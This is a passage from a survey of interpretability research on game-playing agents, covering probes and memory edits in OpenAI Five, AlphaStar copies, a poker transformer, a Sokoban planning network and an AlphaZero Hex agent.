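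The researchers also looked for single neurons that encoded a fact. They recorded 100 games and, for each fact, found the neuron and threshold that best separated "yes" from "no". They called a neuron distinctly selective if its threshold gave the right answer in more than 97% of the 450,000 recorded steps. The full agent had four such neurons and the self-play agent had two. One was active when the agent's teammate was holding the flag and inactive otherwise. After 45,000 training games, this fact could be decoded only from many neurons together, but by about 200,000 games the single neuron had emerged.

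An accuracy of 97% means less for rare events, since always answering "no" is right 97% of the time about something that happens in 3% of steps. But a saliency map gives some independent support for one of the neurons, which indicated whether an opponent was holding a flag. At first the neuron was most sensitive to the opponent carrying the flag. Two steps later it was sensitive to both opponents, and after the carrier had been tagged and the flag returned, to the on-screen information. A neuron that responds to different evidence for the same fact looks more like part of a situation model than a detector for one pattern of pixels.

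Studying behaviour was still enough to beat this agent in one setting. Two professional games testers played against a pair of agents on a single complex map, mapped the agents' preferred routes and learned to avoid them. After six hours they won consistently. When the map changed every game, as it had in training, their record of the agents' habits did not transfer, and they won only 25% of the time.

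### Labels for events minutes away

OpenAI Five posed a harder problem, because a Dota 2 team may prepare an attack long before it happens. Berner and colleagues asked whether the agent plans to attack a tower or does as much damage as it can in the next few seconds. In *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019) tried to answer this by using MLPs as nonlinear probes to decode future events from each hero's LSTM state.

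The decoders predicted "milestones", such as a hero helping to destroy a certain tower or the enemy destroying one of the team's buildings. A label of 1 for "a tower will fall at some point" would be nearly useless, because towers fall in most games. The researchers wanted a label that grows as the event approaches. If the next milestone is T steps away, the label should be γ^T, where γ is slightly below 1. At the moment of the milestone, T is 0 and the label is 1. One step earlier it is γ times as large, and so on back through the game. Let x_t be 1 if the milestone happens at step t and 0 otherwise. Working backwards from the end of the game, the rule is

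y_t = max(γ · y_{t+1}, x_t).

Suppose γ is 0.9 and a game has six steps. In the first row below, a tower falls at step 4. In the second row, one tower falls at step 4 and another at step 6.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tower falls | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Two towers fall | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |

At step 4 of the second game, the rule compares 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 with 1 and keeps the larger. The label therefore always refers to the nearest milestone and never exceeds 1. For rewards such as gold, where amounts should accumulate, Raiman and colleagues used a sum instead: y_t = γ · y_{t+1} + x_t.

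The actual value of γ was 1 − 1/900. The agent acts 7.5 times per second, so an event 30 seconds away is 225 steps away and has a label of 0.78. At 60 seconds the label is 0.61, and at 90 seconds it is 0.47.

The training system processed games in slices of 34 seconds, so a milestone often fell after the end of the slice. When it did, the researchers substituted the decoder's own prediction at the end of the slice. If the slice ends in 100 steps and the decoder's output there is 0.6, the label for the current step is 0.6 × γ^100, or 0.54. This spreads information about distant events backwards from slice to slice as training proceeds.

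The output depends on both how likely an event is and how soon it would happen. A value of 0.47 could mean that an attack is certain to happen in 90 seconds, or that there is a 61% chance of one in 30 seconds. Berner and colleagues therefore warn against reading these outputs as calibrated probabilities.

### The evaluation and the OG matches

Raiman and colleagues tested the decoders on 1,000 self-play games. They turned the continuous outputs into yes-or-no forecasts using a threshold chosen on 4,000 other games. They measured recall, the share of events that the decoders forecast, and the F1 score, which also penalises false alarms. Forecasts of the team's own objectives stopped improving after about 10,000 versions of the agent, while forecasts of enemy objectives improved until the end of training, at about version 56,000. As training continued, the decoders' first correct forecast of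 each event also came further ahead of the event. The researchers concluded that the agent plans its objectives 30 to 90 seconds in advance.

They then ran the decoders on the two matches against OG. In the first match, the decoders predicted an attack on the towers in the middle of the map, and 55 seconds later the team was about to destroy them. By then the prediction also included towers inside the enemy base, which the team attacked 29 seconds later. In the second match, the decoders predicted an attack on a tower at the top of the map. The team approached it 27 seconds later, and the prediction expanded to include a tower on the left side of the enemy base. After another 36 seconds, an enemy hero arrived to defend that tower, and the decoders no longer predicted a continued attack.

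Each hero has its own hidden state, so the forecasts could differ within the team. Berner and colleagues found several attacks in the first match in which all five heroes took part, as their decoders had forecast. In a few other cases the decoders left out one or two heroes, who were busy elsewhere on the map. At one point two heroes attacked a tower and their forecasts rose, but the human players chased them away and the forecasts fell to zero. Half a minute later, the team's small computer-controlled soldiers destroyed the tower.

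### Forecasts without plans

An agent plans an attack only if it represents the attack in advance and chooses its moves partly because of that representation. The study's decoders could have made the same forecasts from the memory of an agent that does not plan. The clearest sign of this is that they also forecast the destruction of the team's own buildings and the deaths of its heroes, which the agent was certainly not planning. If the hidden state contains enough information about positions, health and the state of the towers to predict the enemy's next success, it may well contain enough to predict the team's own.

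All of that information is also in the agent's observations. Raiman and colleagues reported no decoder trained on the observations alone, so nobody knows how much the memory added. Forecasting from observations can work in such games. *Forward Modeling for Partial Observation Strategy Games* (Synnaeve, 2018) describes networks that learned from human games of the original StarCraft to predict what the fog of war hides. A rule-based program won more often against several strong opponents when it used these predictions of enemy units. The networks did not play the game themselves, so they had no plans of their own to decode.

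Another difficulty is that OpenAI Five computes its next action directly from the LSTM state, so that state must contain whatever determines the next move. If all five heroes are about to step towards a tower, a decoder can forecast an attack from those steps alone. Behaviour that follows a fixed habit would be just as easy to forecast. In the detector example, a decoder could forecast agent B's detectors a minute ahead from any trace of the game time in B's activations, although B has never represented a cloaked unit.

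The abandoned attacks also do not show whether the agent had a plan. The forecast would fall if the agent dropped a plan when defenders arrived, but also if it had no plan and its chances of destroying the tower had just become worse.

A useful first check would be to train a decoder on the observations alone. If it did as well as the decoders of the LSTM state, the case for planning would lose most of its support. If it did worse, the memory would contain extra information about the future, but that information might be a record of where enemies were last seen rather than a plan. The direct test is to change the decoded plan inside the network and see whether the heroes go to a different tower. Raiman and colleagues did not try this, though other researchers later did something similar with an agent that plays the puzzle game Sokoban.

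Editing an agent's memory can fail to change its behaviour even when decoding succeeds. In *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent*, a 2026 blog post, calvinkcao trained two agents to reach separate goals through three corridors. By the fifth step, a linear probe of one agent's memory predicted the other's corridor with an F1 score of 0.90, compared with 0.34 at the start. Adding the probe's direction for a different corridor to the memory barely changed the agent's later actions. The agent may have stored its partner's goal in a form that the probe's direction did not capture. The probe may instead have picked up the partner's visible position, since the partner had been walking for a while by then.

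The OpenAI Five study still shows that the LSTM state came to contain information about events more than a minute away, even though training passed error signals back through only 16 steps, about two seconds of play. The researchers blocked the milestone decoders' error signals from reaching the agent, so training those decoders did not put the information there. The decoder for the probability of winning was an exception and influenced the agent slightly.

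The improvement during training is also real, but it is harder to interpret because a stronger agent may play more regular games, which are easier to forecast from any source. The researchers avoided this problem for the probability of winning by running successive versions of a second agent, trained from scratch, on the same recorded match against OG. Its estimates gradually approached those of the agent that had played the match, so two different networks had learned to evaluate the same situations in nearly the same way.

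OpenAI also used the decoders to make game decisions. A script used the forecast of each hero's final wealth rank to decide who should buy items for the team, and a drafting program chose heroes by comparing the predicted chances of winning for about 4.9 million possible line-ups. Both uses required good forecasts, whether or not the agent had plans.

### What is public about AlphaStar's memory

Far less is known about how AlphaStar represents the game. DeepMind's January announcement (2019) included an animation of the second match against MaNa, showing the network's raw input, its activations, some candidate actions and its predicted outcome. The animation does not show which facts the activations encode. No published study appears to have trained probes on DeepMind's own AlphaStar agents, and the released replays can't be used for this because they don't include the hidden states.

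The closest experiment to decoding AlphaStar's memory used a copy of the agent. In *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2023) at Tencent rebuilt AlphaStar and trained it with fewer resources. They had it play 150 matches against each of four opponents with different strategies and plotted its LSTM states with t-SNE, as Zahavy and colleagues had done for their state maps. The states showed no obvious separation by opponent at any stage of the game.

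The t-SNE plot is not enough to conclude that the copy failed to represent its opponent's strategy, though such a failure would fit the viewers' complaint that AlphaStar hardly adapts to what it scouts. t-SNE arranges states by overall similarity. If most of the LSTM state concerns the agent's own army and economy, a smaller part about the opponent could be invisible in the plot and still be easy for a linear probe to decode. The copy had also trained for only days, on one game map and with one race, so even a successful probe would have shown little about the Grandmaster-level agents.

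### Training an agent to predict its opponent

Huang and colleagues built an estimate of the opponent's strategy into their own agent, ROA-Star, instead of searching the memory for one. They first trained a separate network on about 121,000 human replays. Its encoder receives only what the player has seen of the enemy and compresses it into a short list of numbers, the strategy embedding. Its decoder uses the embedding to predict what the fog hides: the number of each type of unit and building, the technologies the enemy is researching, and the locations of its key buildings. The researchers then froze the encoder and fed the embedding to the agent as an additional input during league training.

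On 3,000 other human replays, the predictions had a mean average precision of 0.73 for technologies under research and 0.75 for key buildings hidden away from the enemy's base. Average precision is 1 for a perfect ranking of cases and roughly equals the frequency of the event for random guesses. Most of these events were infrequent. Thirty seconds into a game, the embeddings for the four opponents were indistinguishable, since all four had built only workers. They still overlapped in the third minute and were clearly distinct by the sixth.

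The agent also received a reward for scouting, based on the prediction network's cross-entropy. For each hidden fact, this is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the truth. Suppose the enemy has secretly built a Dark Shrine, which allows it to produce cloaked Dark Templars, and the network gives this a probability of 20%. The cross-entropy for that fact is 1.61. If a scout's discoveries raise the probability to 80% within the next 30 seconds, the cross-entropy falls to 0.22, and the agent receives the difference as a reward. There is no penalty when uncertainty grows, because the later stages of a game are harder to predict.

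To measure the effect, the researchers added the embedding and the scouting reward to their copy of AlphaStar, trained it for five days, and compared it with a copy that had neither.

| Opponent's strategy | Win rate of the AlphaStar copy | Win rate with opponent prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Early attack with Void Rays | 54% | 60% |
| Hidden Dark Shrine | 50% | 56% |
| Stalkers with a teleport upgrade | 22% | 52% |
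| Attack with Disruptors | 48% | 58% |

The new agent changed its buildings more readily from one opponent to another. Against the Dark Templars it built more Photon Cannons, which can detect cloaked units, so it behaved more like agent A in the detector example. After 50 days of training, the full ROA-Star agent won 32 of 60 games against three top professionals.

Researchers can read the embedding with some confidence because they trained a decoder for it, whereas with an ordinary LSTM they have to use a probe to find out what it encodes. They can be less certain that the policy relies on the embedding. The comparison changed two things at once, and the agent may have won more because it scouted more and then reacted to the units it saw. Researchers could test whether the policy uses the embedding by keeping the observations the same and swapping in the embedding from a game against Dark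 Templars. If the agent relies on the embedding, it should become more likely to build detectors.

The embedding also covers only what its makers chose to predict, in terms learned from human games. Those terms may not describe an unfamiliar strategy well, and the agent's own LSTM may contain estimates that the embedding lacks.

### Hand strength in a poker transformer

Poker offers a cleaner test of decoded beliefs because a program can calculate what a player should believe about the hidden cards. In *Emergent World Beliefs*, Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (December 2025) trained a version of the language model GPT-2 on more than two million computer-generated hands of six-player Texas Hold'em. The model is a transformer, a network that passes a sequence of symbols through a stack of layers. It learned to fill in missing symbols in written records of the hands and received no reward for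 winning, so it predicts poker games more than it plays them.

The researchers first probed for hand rank, the category of a player's best combination of cards, such as a pair or three of a kind. They limited the number of examples of common ranks so that a probe could not succeed by always predicting the most frequent one. On new hands, a linear probe was right about 80% of the time and a two-layer MLP about 98%. Hand rank follows by rule from the player's own cards and the cards on the table, so it is not a belief about anything hidden. The gap between the probes suggests that the model had not fully put hand rank into a form that a linear probe could read, and that the MLP computed part of it.

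The second target was equity, a hand's chance of winning as estimated by simulation. The researchers hid every private card except those of one player, and an MLP probe predicted that player's equity from the model's activations with a correlation of 0.59, accounting for about 35% of the variation. The activations therefore contain some information about the chance of winning, but the probe recovered only a rough estimate.

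Both signals were strongest in the early layers, and the equity signal faded deeper in the network. The main results come from the first layer. Kamel and colleagues suggest that the later layers discard details not needed to predict the next symbol. The network could, for example, use equity early to form an expectation about the next bet and then discard it. But the same pattern would appear if the first layer merely passed on the identities of the cards and the probe calculated the strength of the hand from them. An untrained transformer also passes on the cards, so a similar probe might work on it too. The paper reports no comparison with an untrained network or with the raw cards, and no intervention.

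The paper's own theory is another reason for caution. The paper proves that, under a fixed way of playing, the probability of any future event is a weighted sum of the probabilities in the belief state. If the network stored its belief state directly, a linear probe should therefore be enough to predict such events. But the equity result comes from a nonlinear probe, which could succeed without any stored belief.

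A strong signal in the first layer is thus weak evidence for a belief that the network uses. Equity is also an awkward target because it depends heavily on cards the model can see. A sharper experiment would keep the visible cards the same, change only how an opponent has bet, and probe for that opponent's hidden hand. After a large raise from a cautious player, a belief state should shift towards strong hands by the amount Bayes' rule gives. A baseline given only the visible cards could not reproduce that shift. Researchers could then alter the decoded belief and check whether the model's predictions of the next bets change to match.

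## Planning in Sokoban: behavioural tests and changes to internal plans

Other researchers have changed a decoded plan inside a network, a test the OpenAI Five study did not include. They used a much smaller model-free agent that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. The player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. It can push only one box at a time and cannot pull, so a box in a corner stays there, and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The standard levels have four boxes, four targets and a playable area of eight by eight squares. The agent sees the whole board. It gets a reward for each box it pushes onto a target, a larger reward for finishing the level, and a small penalty for every step.

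### A network with the layout of the board

*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced the agent's network, the deep repeated ConvLSTM (DRC). The DRC's memory is a grid that matches the board, rather than the single list of numbers used by an ordinary LSTM, and each of the network's three layers holds 32 numbers for every square. A layer updates each square by combining the numbers for that square and its eight neighbours, using the same small blocks of weights, called kernels, everywhere on the board. Each layer also receives a rough summary of the whole grid, so some information can travel faster than one square at a time.

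The network makes three passes, called ticks, through its three layers before every move. Its memory carries over between ticks and between moves, so the network can keep working on a problem as the game continues. Nobody gave it the rules of Sokoban or a procedure for searching through possible moves.

### Behaviour that resembles planning

Guez and colleagues asked whether such an agent could learn to plan, and they explicitly judged planning by behaviour. They argued that a definition based on mechanism might exclude a network that imitated a planner almost perfectly. By their criteria, a planning agent should be able to cope with new situations, learn from fairly little data, and play better when it has more time to think.

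The DRC did well on all three. After a billion training steps, it solved 99% of new levels. I2A, an agent with a built-in model for simulating future moves, solved 84%. On levels with seven boxes instead of four, the DRC's success rate fell by only 3.5%. When it trained on only 10,000 levels, its success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on the training levels. For a version with one layer and one tick, the gap was 33.5 points.

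To test whether the agent could use extra time to think, the researchers forced it to stand still for up to ten steps at the start of each level. The board did not change, so the pause gave the agent more computation but no new information. On a harder set of levels, pausing raised the success rate by about 5%. A network with an ordinary LSTM memory did not improve.

These tests rule out a memorised list of solutions, but a network could pass them by learning many local rules of thumb, such as not pushing a box against a wall that has no target. The rules would apply to any layout, so the network would handle new levels and extra boxes. It could also benefit from standing still, because information about a distant wall may need several updates to reach the square where it matters. Such a network would perform better with extra time without representing a sequence of future moves.

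### Two facts about every square

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for those future moves in the memory of a DRC agent they had trained. They counted an agent as planning if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets the result influence what it does. This definition does not require a separate world model.

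What happens on a Sokoban square depends on the neighbouring squares, so the researchers guessed that the network would store its plan square by square. They defined two concepts for each square. "Agent approach direction" records whether the agent will step onto the square again and, if so, the direction of the next such step. "Box push direction" records whether a box will be pushed off the square again and, if so, the direction of the next such push. Each concept has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. The correct labels depend on the agent's later behaviour, so the researchers could assign them only after the level had ended.

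They trained linear probes on 3,000 levels and tested them on 1,000 others. A 1×1 probe received only the 32 numbers that one layer stored for the square in question. A 3×3 probe also received the numbers for the eight surrounding squares. As a baseline, the researchers trained probes of the same shape on the raw observation. They scored each probe by its F1 for each of the five values, averaged with equal weight. A probe that always answered "never" would be right about most squares but would score at most 0.2. These are the averages for the third layer:

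| What the probe predicts | 1×1, memory | 1×1, observation | 3×3, memory | 3×3, observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player's next step onto the square | 0.85 | 0.23 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Next push of a box off the square | 0.87 | 0.25 | 0.94 | 0.52 |

The 1×1 baseline is a weak comparison because the observation of one square shows only what is on it, while the memory at that square can include information gathered from elsewhere over several ticks. It is more informative that the memory probes gained little from the neighbouring squares. The network had evidently stored, at each square, most of what it had computed about that square's future.

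Together, the predictions for all squares form a map of the agent's intended moves. The following board is an invented example, where # is a wall, @ is the player, T is the target, and the box starts on the uppermost arrow. Each arrow shows the decoded direction of the next push off that square, and a dot means "never".

```
# # # # # # #
# @ . . . . #
# . ↓ . # . #
# . ↓ . . . #
# . → → → T #
# # # # # # #
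```

The player should push the box down twice, walk around to its left side and push it right three times. The arrows show the box's route but not the player's walk, which the other concept covers. In the real agent, the decoded arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, though often with a few errors early in a level.

Bush and colleagues also tested the more obvious hypothesis that the network stores a list of its next ten actions. Probes that read an entire layer, with 64 times as many parameters, predicted those actions only slightly better than probes of the observation did. Researchers who had tested only this hypothesis might have concluded that the agent had no plan.

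### Watching a plan form

Because the probes work at every tick, the researchers could follow a plan as it developed. Several routes often grew at once, forward from boxes and backward from targets until they met. In one level, the first decoded route sent a box down a short corridor. The player could never have got behind the box to push it round the corner, and the box would have cut off another part of the board. Over the next few ticks, a longer, workable route replaced the short one. In other levels, two boxes initially had routes to the same target, and one of them later switched to another target.

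The researchers built most of these levels by hand to make the plans easy to see, so the examples do not show how often each pattern occurs. A larger test on 1,000 levels supports the general picture. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, or 15 ticks, the decoded plans matched its later moves increasingly well over those ticks.

They also designed a behavioural test based on the idea that the agent builds routes backward from their ends. Each level had a box and a target at the far end of a corridor, and a second box beside another target at the entrance. Pushing the second box onto the nearby target is tempting, but it permanently blocks the corridor. If the agent has to trace a route back from the far end before it can detect this problem, longer corridors should require more thinking time. To solve at least half of the levels at each corridor length, the agent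 needed no extra thinking steps for length 2, one for length 6, two for length 10 and three for length 14.

The slow spread of local information could produce the same pattern of success and failure. The probes decoded a path for the player that spread back along the corridor. Once it reached the entrance, the plan for the first push changed.

### Changing the plan

To test whether the agent used the decoded plan, Bush and colleagues edited the plan in the agent's memory. A 1×1 probe has 32 weights, w, for each possible answer, and its score for that answer is w · g, where g is the 32 numbers in memory for a given square. The researchers chose an answer and replaced g with g + w, using that answer's weights, which raises its score at that square by w · w.

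The researchers prepared 200 levels in which the player could take a short or a long path to the boxes, and 200 in which one box could take a short or a long route to a target. Without intervention, the agent chose the short option. At every step, they added the weights for "never" to the squares of the short route. They also added the weights for the appropriate direction to the first square of the long route, until the player or the box had made that first move. They counted an intervention as a success only if the agent solved the whole level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the tests with random weights of similar size.

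| Layer edited | Player's path, probe weights | Player's path, random weights | Box's route, probe weights | Box's route, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random weights matter because scrambling an agent's memory of those squares might be enough to make it abandon the short route. That evidently happens sometimes, and the results varied widely from one set of random weights to another. The probe weights worked far more often, and in the examples the researchers showed, the rest of the decoded plan changed to follow the long route.

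Another experiment is even harder to explain as damage, because the change improved the agent's play. In 200 levels of the blocked-corridor kind, the agent failed every time unless it had extra thinking time. The researchers added a single arrow to its memory, either for the player entering the corridor or for the nearby box moving out of the way. At suitable strengths and in suitable layers, the arrow let the agent solve levels it would otherwise have lost. In the second layer, the arrow for the player worked well, but the arrow for the box did no better than random weights.

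### Harder levels and a stricter edit

In a concurrent study, *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) studied a separately trained DRC agent. Their probe for box directions predicted over 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. Solving an ordinary level typically takes about 30 steps, so the agent's memory could contain a box's route from start to finish.

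They considered the levels with two routes too simple, so they tested interventions on situations from the hardest standard set. They changed the memory just enough to raise the probe's score for the desired direction to a chosen value, instead of adding a fixed amount, and set the scores for the other directions to zero. They then checked whether the agent's action changed accordingly. In the last column below, a case counts as a success if at least one alternative worked without creating an obvious dead end.

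| What the probe predicts | F1 of the prediction | Interventions that worked, average | Interventions that worked, best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of box moves | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the player's moves | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box moves next | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Which target comes next | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The probe predicted the next box fairly well, but editing what it read hardly affected the agent. A researcher who saw only the second column might have thought that the agent chose a box first and then acted on that choice. The agent also tended to resist pushes that would trap a box, which fits the gap between the average and the best alternative for box moves. One would expect this resistance if the agent's memory of other squares still contained evidence against those pushes. When the researchers stopped intervening, the agent usually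 formed a better plan and followed it.

The same probes helped explain why thinking time improves play. Taufeeque and colleagues looked at levels that the agent solved only when given six extra thinking steps. Without them, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early, before its plan was long enough to show that this would make the level unsolvable.

### Walking in circles

The agent sometimes walked in a circle and returned to its starting point without touching a box, even though every step reduced its reward. Taufeeque and colleagues suspected that it had learned to pace to gain time to compute. Most of the 13,702 cycles they recorded on medium-difficulty levels began within the first five steps, when a mistake does the most harm.

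The decoded plans supported this explanation. At the start of a cycle on the hard levels, the plan's F1 was 51%, compared with 68% at similar moments outside cycles. During a cycle, the plan grew by about 2.0 squares per step, compared with 1.4 otherwise. Two purely behavioural tests supported the explanation too. Forcing the agent to think for six steps removed about three quarters of the early cycles. When the researchers replaced a cycle with an equally long pause, the agent then made the same moves as it had after the cycle for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels.

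They also retrained the agent with the option of standing still for a smaller penalty. The smaller the penalty, the more the agent stood still, while the total time it spent pausing and cycling stayed roughly constant. A small share of the cycles may still be accidental, but a viewer who saw only the original games would have had little reason to think the wandering was useful.

### From probes to weights

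These experiments did not explain how the network builds a plan. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined the network's weights in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. Each of the DRC's three layers has 32 numbers per square, which makes 96 "channels", each a complete grid. The researchers inspected all of them by hand.

They labelled 59 channels as path channels. A typical one has a high value on every square from which a box will be pushed in a particular direction, so the planned directions can be read without a probe. Some channels cover roughly the next ten steps, and others cover later steps. If two boxes must cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel stores the second push until the first is over.

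To check the labels, the researchers repeatedly erased what a group of channels had stored from earlier steps, but let the network recompute it from the current board. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6% when they erased the path channels and by 10.5% when they erased the other 37. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still reduced it by 41.3%, so the number of channels erased did not fully explain the difference. Editing path channels also changed the agent's next action more reliably than editing through the earlier probes, especially for the player's own moves, where success rose from 20.7% to 53.2%. The researchers concluded that the probes had partly relied on channels that were correlated with the plan but did not drive it.

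The network extends the routes in its path channels using "plan extension kernels". In a row of six squares with a box on the first and a target on the last, the network's input weights switch on the "push right" channel at square 1, where the box is, and at square 5, next to the target. One kernel extends the route forward by switching on the square to the right of an active one, and another extends it backward by switching on the square to the left. After one update, squares 1, 2, 4 and 5 are active. The next update activates square 3, which completes the route. Negative signals at the target and at walls stop the route from growing past them.

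Other kernels let a route turn a corner, but they are weaker than the kernels for straight lines, so routes turn mainly when they cannot continue straight. If two directions compete on one square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger stays active. When the researchers removed the connections between two competing directions, both routes stayed active.

These kernels contain part of a world model, because they encode that pushing a box right moves it one square right. The path channels contain part of a situation model, the agent's prediction of what will happen next. The network learned both without being trained directly to represent either.

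### Pruning a dead end

The same kernels can undo a bad route. In one large test level, a route growing backward from the target came to a fork. The kernels for straight lines are stronger, so the route continued straight, turned at a wall and ran into a second wall. There the channel's value became strongly negative. The kernels that had extended the route passed this negative value back along it, which weakened the choice made at the fork. The other branch then became active and eventually met the route coming from the box.

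To test this account, Taufeeque and colleagues made the values at the second wall positive. The network stopped backing out of the dead end and instead planned a route straight through the wall. They then collected similar cases from 512 levels, in which a planned square lost more than half its activation just after a neighbouring square turned negative. Reversing the negative value prevented the loss in 85% of cases for long-term channels and 49% for short-term ones. Negative values in the short-term channels probably also have other functions, including the competition between directions.

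According to the analysis of the weights, no channel records the length of a route. The agent normally takes the shortest route because that route connects first. This mechanism also led to the prediction that the agent could be made to take the longer of two routes. An observer would have been unlikely to predict this, because the agent's usual choices suggest that it compares lengths. The researchers placed two unfinished routes in the agent's memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of completion. The agent took the longer one. When the longer route was three squares short and the shorter one two, it took the shorter.

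Understanding the weights also let researchers fix a failure. On boards much larger than those in training, long routes in the network's internal plan faded before they could connect. The original network, with a simple readout in place of its fixed-size final layers, solved zigzag levels up to 15 squares wide. Multiplying the weights that update and maintain its memory by 1.2 raised this limit to 25 squares.

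### Is it search?

Bush and colleagues describe the process as a search that works from both ends and evaluates its plans. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues defined search as generating several plans, evaluating their outcomes and choosing the best, and concluded with low confidence that the agent did not do this. They could not decode a value for each plan, and they found no link between the agent's thinking time and the work a standard search program needed.

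The later work on weights narrows the disagreement. The network represents competing routes at the same time, weakens those that hit obstacles and keeps the one with the strongest activation. That activation is somewhat like an estimate of value, but it doesn't account for the length of the route, which the reward penalises. Whether this counts as "search" depends on how explicit the comparison between routes has to be. Either way, the agent represents moves many steps ahead, discards some that would fail and acts on what remains, which is much more than rules of thumb about the next move would require.

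### What the internal evidence added, and its price

The behavioural tests of 2019 gave good reason to suspect planning, and the internal studies identified the plans, including routes that the agent dropped before acting on them. Someone with unlimited queries could have read the action probabilities after each thinking step and seen the preferred first move change. But they would not have seen the rest of the abandoned route, or that its replacement had been built backward from the far end of a corridor.

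Behavioural evidence was still essential, because only the agent's actions could show that editing its plan changed how it played. The case that the agent paced deliberately would also be much weaker without the forced pauses and the retraining.

The network has only about 1.29 million parameters, but to analyse it, researchers had to guess the right concepts, design hundreds of special levels and label channels by hand. Four other networks, trained from different random starting points, developed similar channels and kernels, so the findings are not specific to one training run. However, 21 of the 96 channels still have no clear interpretation. Taufeeque and colleagues also cannot explain how the agent decides when to switch between boxes, or why moving an irrelevant obstacle slightly sometimes changes its plan.

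Sokoban also made the guesses unusually easy. A plan for a box is a route across squares, the network has a place in memory for each square, and the game record supplies the correct labels. Bush and colleagues acknowledge that without this match between memory and board, researchers would have to probe a whole layer at once, and would also need nonlinear probes if the network did not store the concepts linearly. They found preliminary signs of similar planning in a ResNet, which has no recurrent memory, but its layers also preserve the grid.

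AlphaStar and OpenAI Five keep their memory in LSTMs with no fixed place for each part of the map. In Guez and colleagues' experiments, the Sokoban agent with that kind of memory solved only 74% of new levels, and this type of network gained nothing from extra time to compute. The DRC's success is therefore weak evidence that AlphaStar and OpenAI Five plan in a similar way, though they had far more capacity and training than the Sokoban agents.

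StarCraft II would also require a different kind of plan. In Sokoban, nothing moves unless the player moves it, and the board shows everything needed to work out a complete solution. A StarCraft II player has to prepare for armies it cannot see and for an opponent who may change strategy, so a useful plan would have to include alternatives, such as attacking if the scout finds few defenders or building detectors if it finds signs of cloaked units. No one has yet proposed an equivalent of "box push direction" for such a plan. Researchers would need one before they could repeat the decisive experiment by changing what the agent expects in the unseen parts of the map and checking whether it prepares for a different attack.

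## Hex and chess: when the network's internal answer and its move differ

In the Sokoban studies, editing the decoded plan usually changed the agent's moves, so the internal and behavioural evidence agreed. In Hex and chess, the two kinds of evidence have differed. An agent can play as if it knew a concept before any probe detects that concept in its network, and a network can compute the winning move internally but output a different one.

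The agents in these studies normally combine a network with a tree search, as KataGo does. In the best-known design, DeepMind's AlphaZero, the network has a policy output and a value output, which estimates who will win. The program chooses a move based on how often the search visited each option. During training, the program plays against itself and the policy is adjusted to match those visit counts, so the network gradually learns what the search finds.

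### Concepts in Hex

In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on hexagonal cells, and each tries to connect their own two opposite sides of the board. Stones never move, and the game cannot end in a draw. Players learn standard patterns. The simplest is the bridge, in which two stones share two empty neighbouring cells, and a stone in either cell would join them. If the opponent fills one cell, the player can fill the other, so the two stones are effectively connected.

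In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022), Lovering, Forde and colleagues studied how an AlphaZero agent for 9×9 Hex learned nine such patterns. Seven concern making or blocking connections. The other two mark cells not worth filling, such as "dead" cells, which cannot affect the result whoever takes them. The researchers examined the agent at 21 points in its training, using probes and designed positions.

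The researchers generated about 2,500 boards per pattern, some containing the pattern and others with the same stones scattered. They trained a linear probe on each layer of the network to tell the two kinds apart. As a control, they also trained probes on boards whose cells they had rearranged by a fixed rule. A rearranged board contains the same information, but its patterns mean nothing in Hex. The difference in accuracy between the two sets of probes therefore measures how much better the network encodes real patterns than arbitrary ones.

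The behavioural tests used 100 positions for each of the seven connection patterns. In each position, the agent would win if it used the pattern and lose otherwise. In a bridge test, for example, the opponent fills one of the bridge's two empty cells, and the agent must fill the other at once because the opponent is about to complete a chain.

Such forced positions are necessary because AlphaZero's training rewards winning but not winning quickly. In one position, the agent could have won immediately, but in most of 100 runs the search favoured a move that would win a turn later. When the researchers removed the opponent's threat from the tests, the agent passed fewer of them because it often chose a slower way to win. An observer could easily have concluded, wrongly, that the agent did not represent the pattern.

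By the end of training, the agent could use all seven connection patterns to win. With search, it began to improve on the tests about halfway through training, before the policy network did without search. Test results also began to rise before probe accuracy did. For this comparison, the researchers counted a 5% rise over the starting level as the first improvement. They concluded that the search discovers the patterns and the network learns them later by training to match the search.

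The order of events is good evidence that the agent's correct play did not at first depend on a pattern in the network that a linear probe could read. It is weaker evidence that the search had discovered a concept. In a forced position, a search can succeed just by finding that every other move soon loses, and Lovering and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could pass all their connection tests by blocking the opponent's nearly finished chain. They also did not check whether the agent made mistakes on the same boards as the probes. Still, anyone who judged the network by the agent's play halfway through training would have credited it with knowledge that came from the search.

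The results for useless cells are harder to interpret. In about a quarter of the tests, even the fully trained agent filled them, and the probes detected these patterns less well than the others. The network may have represented them poorly, or training may have done little to discourage wasted moves in games that were already won.

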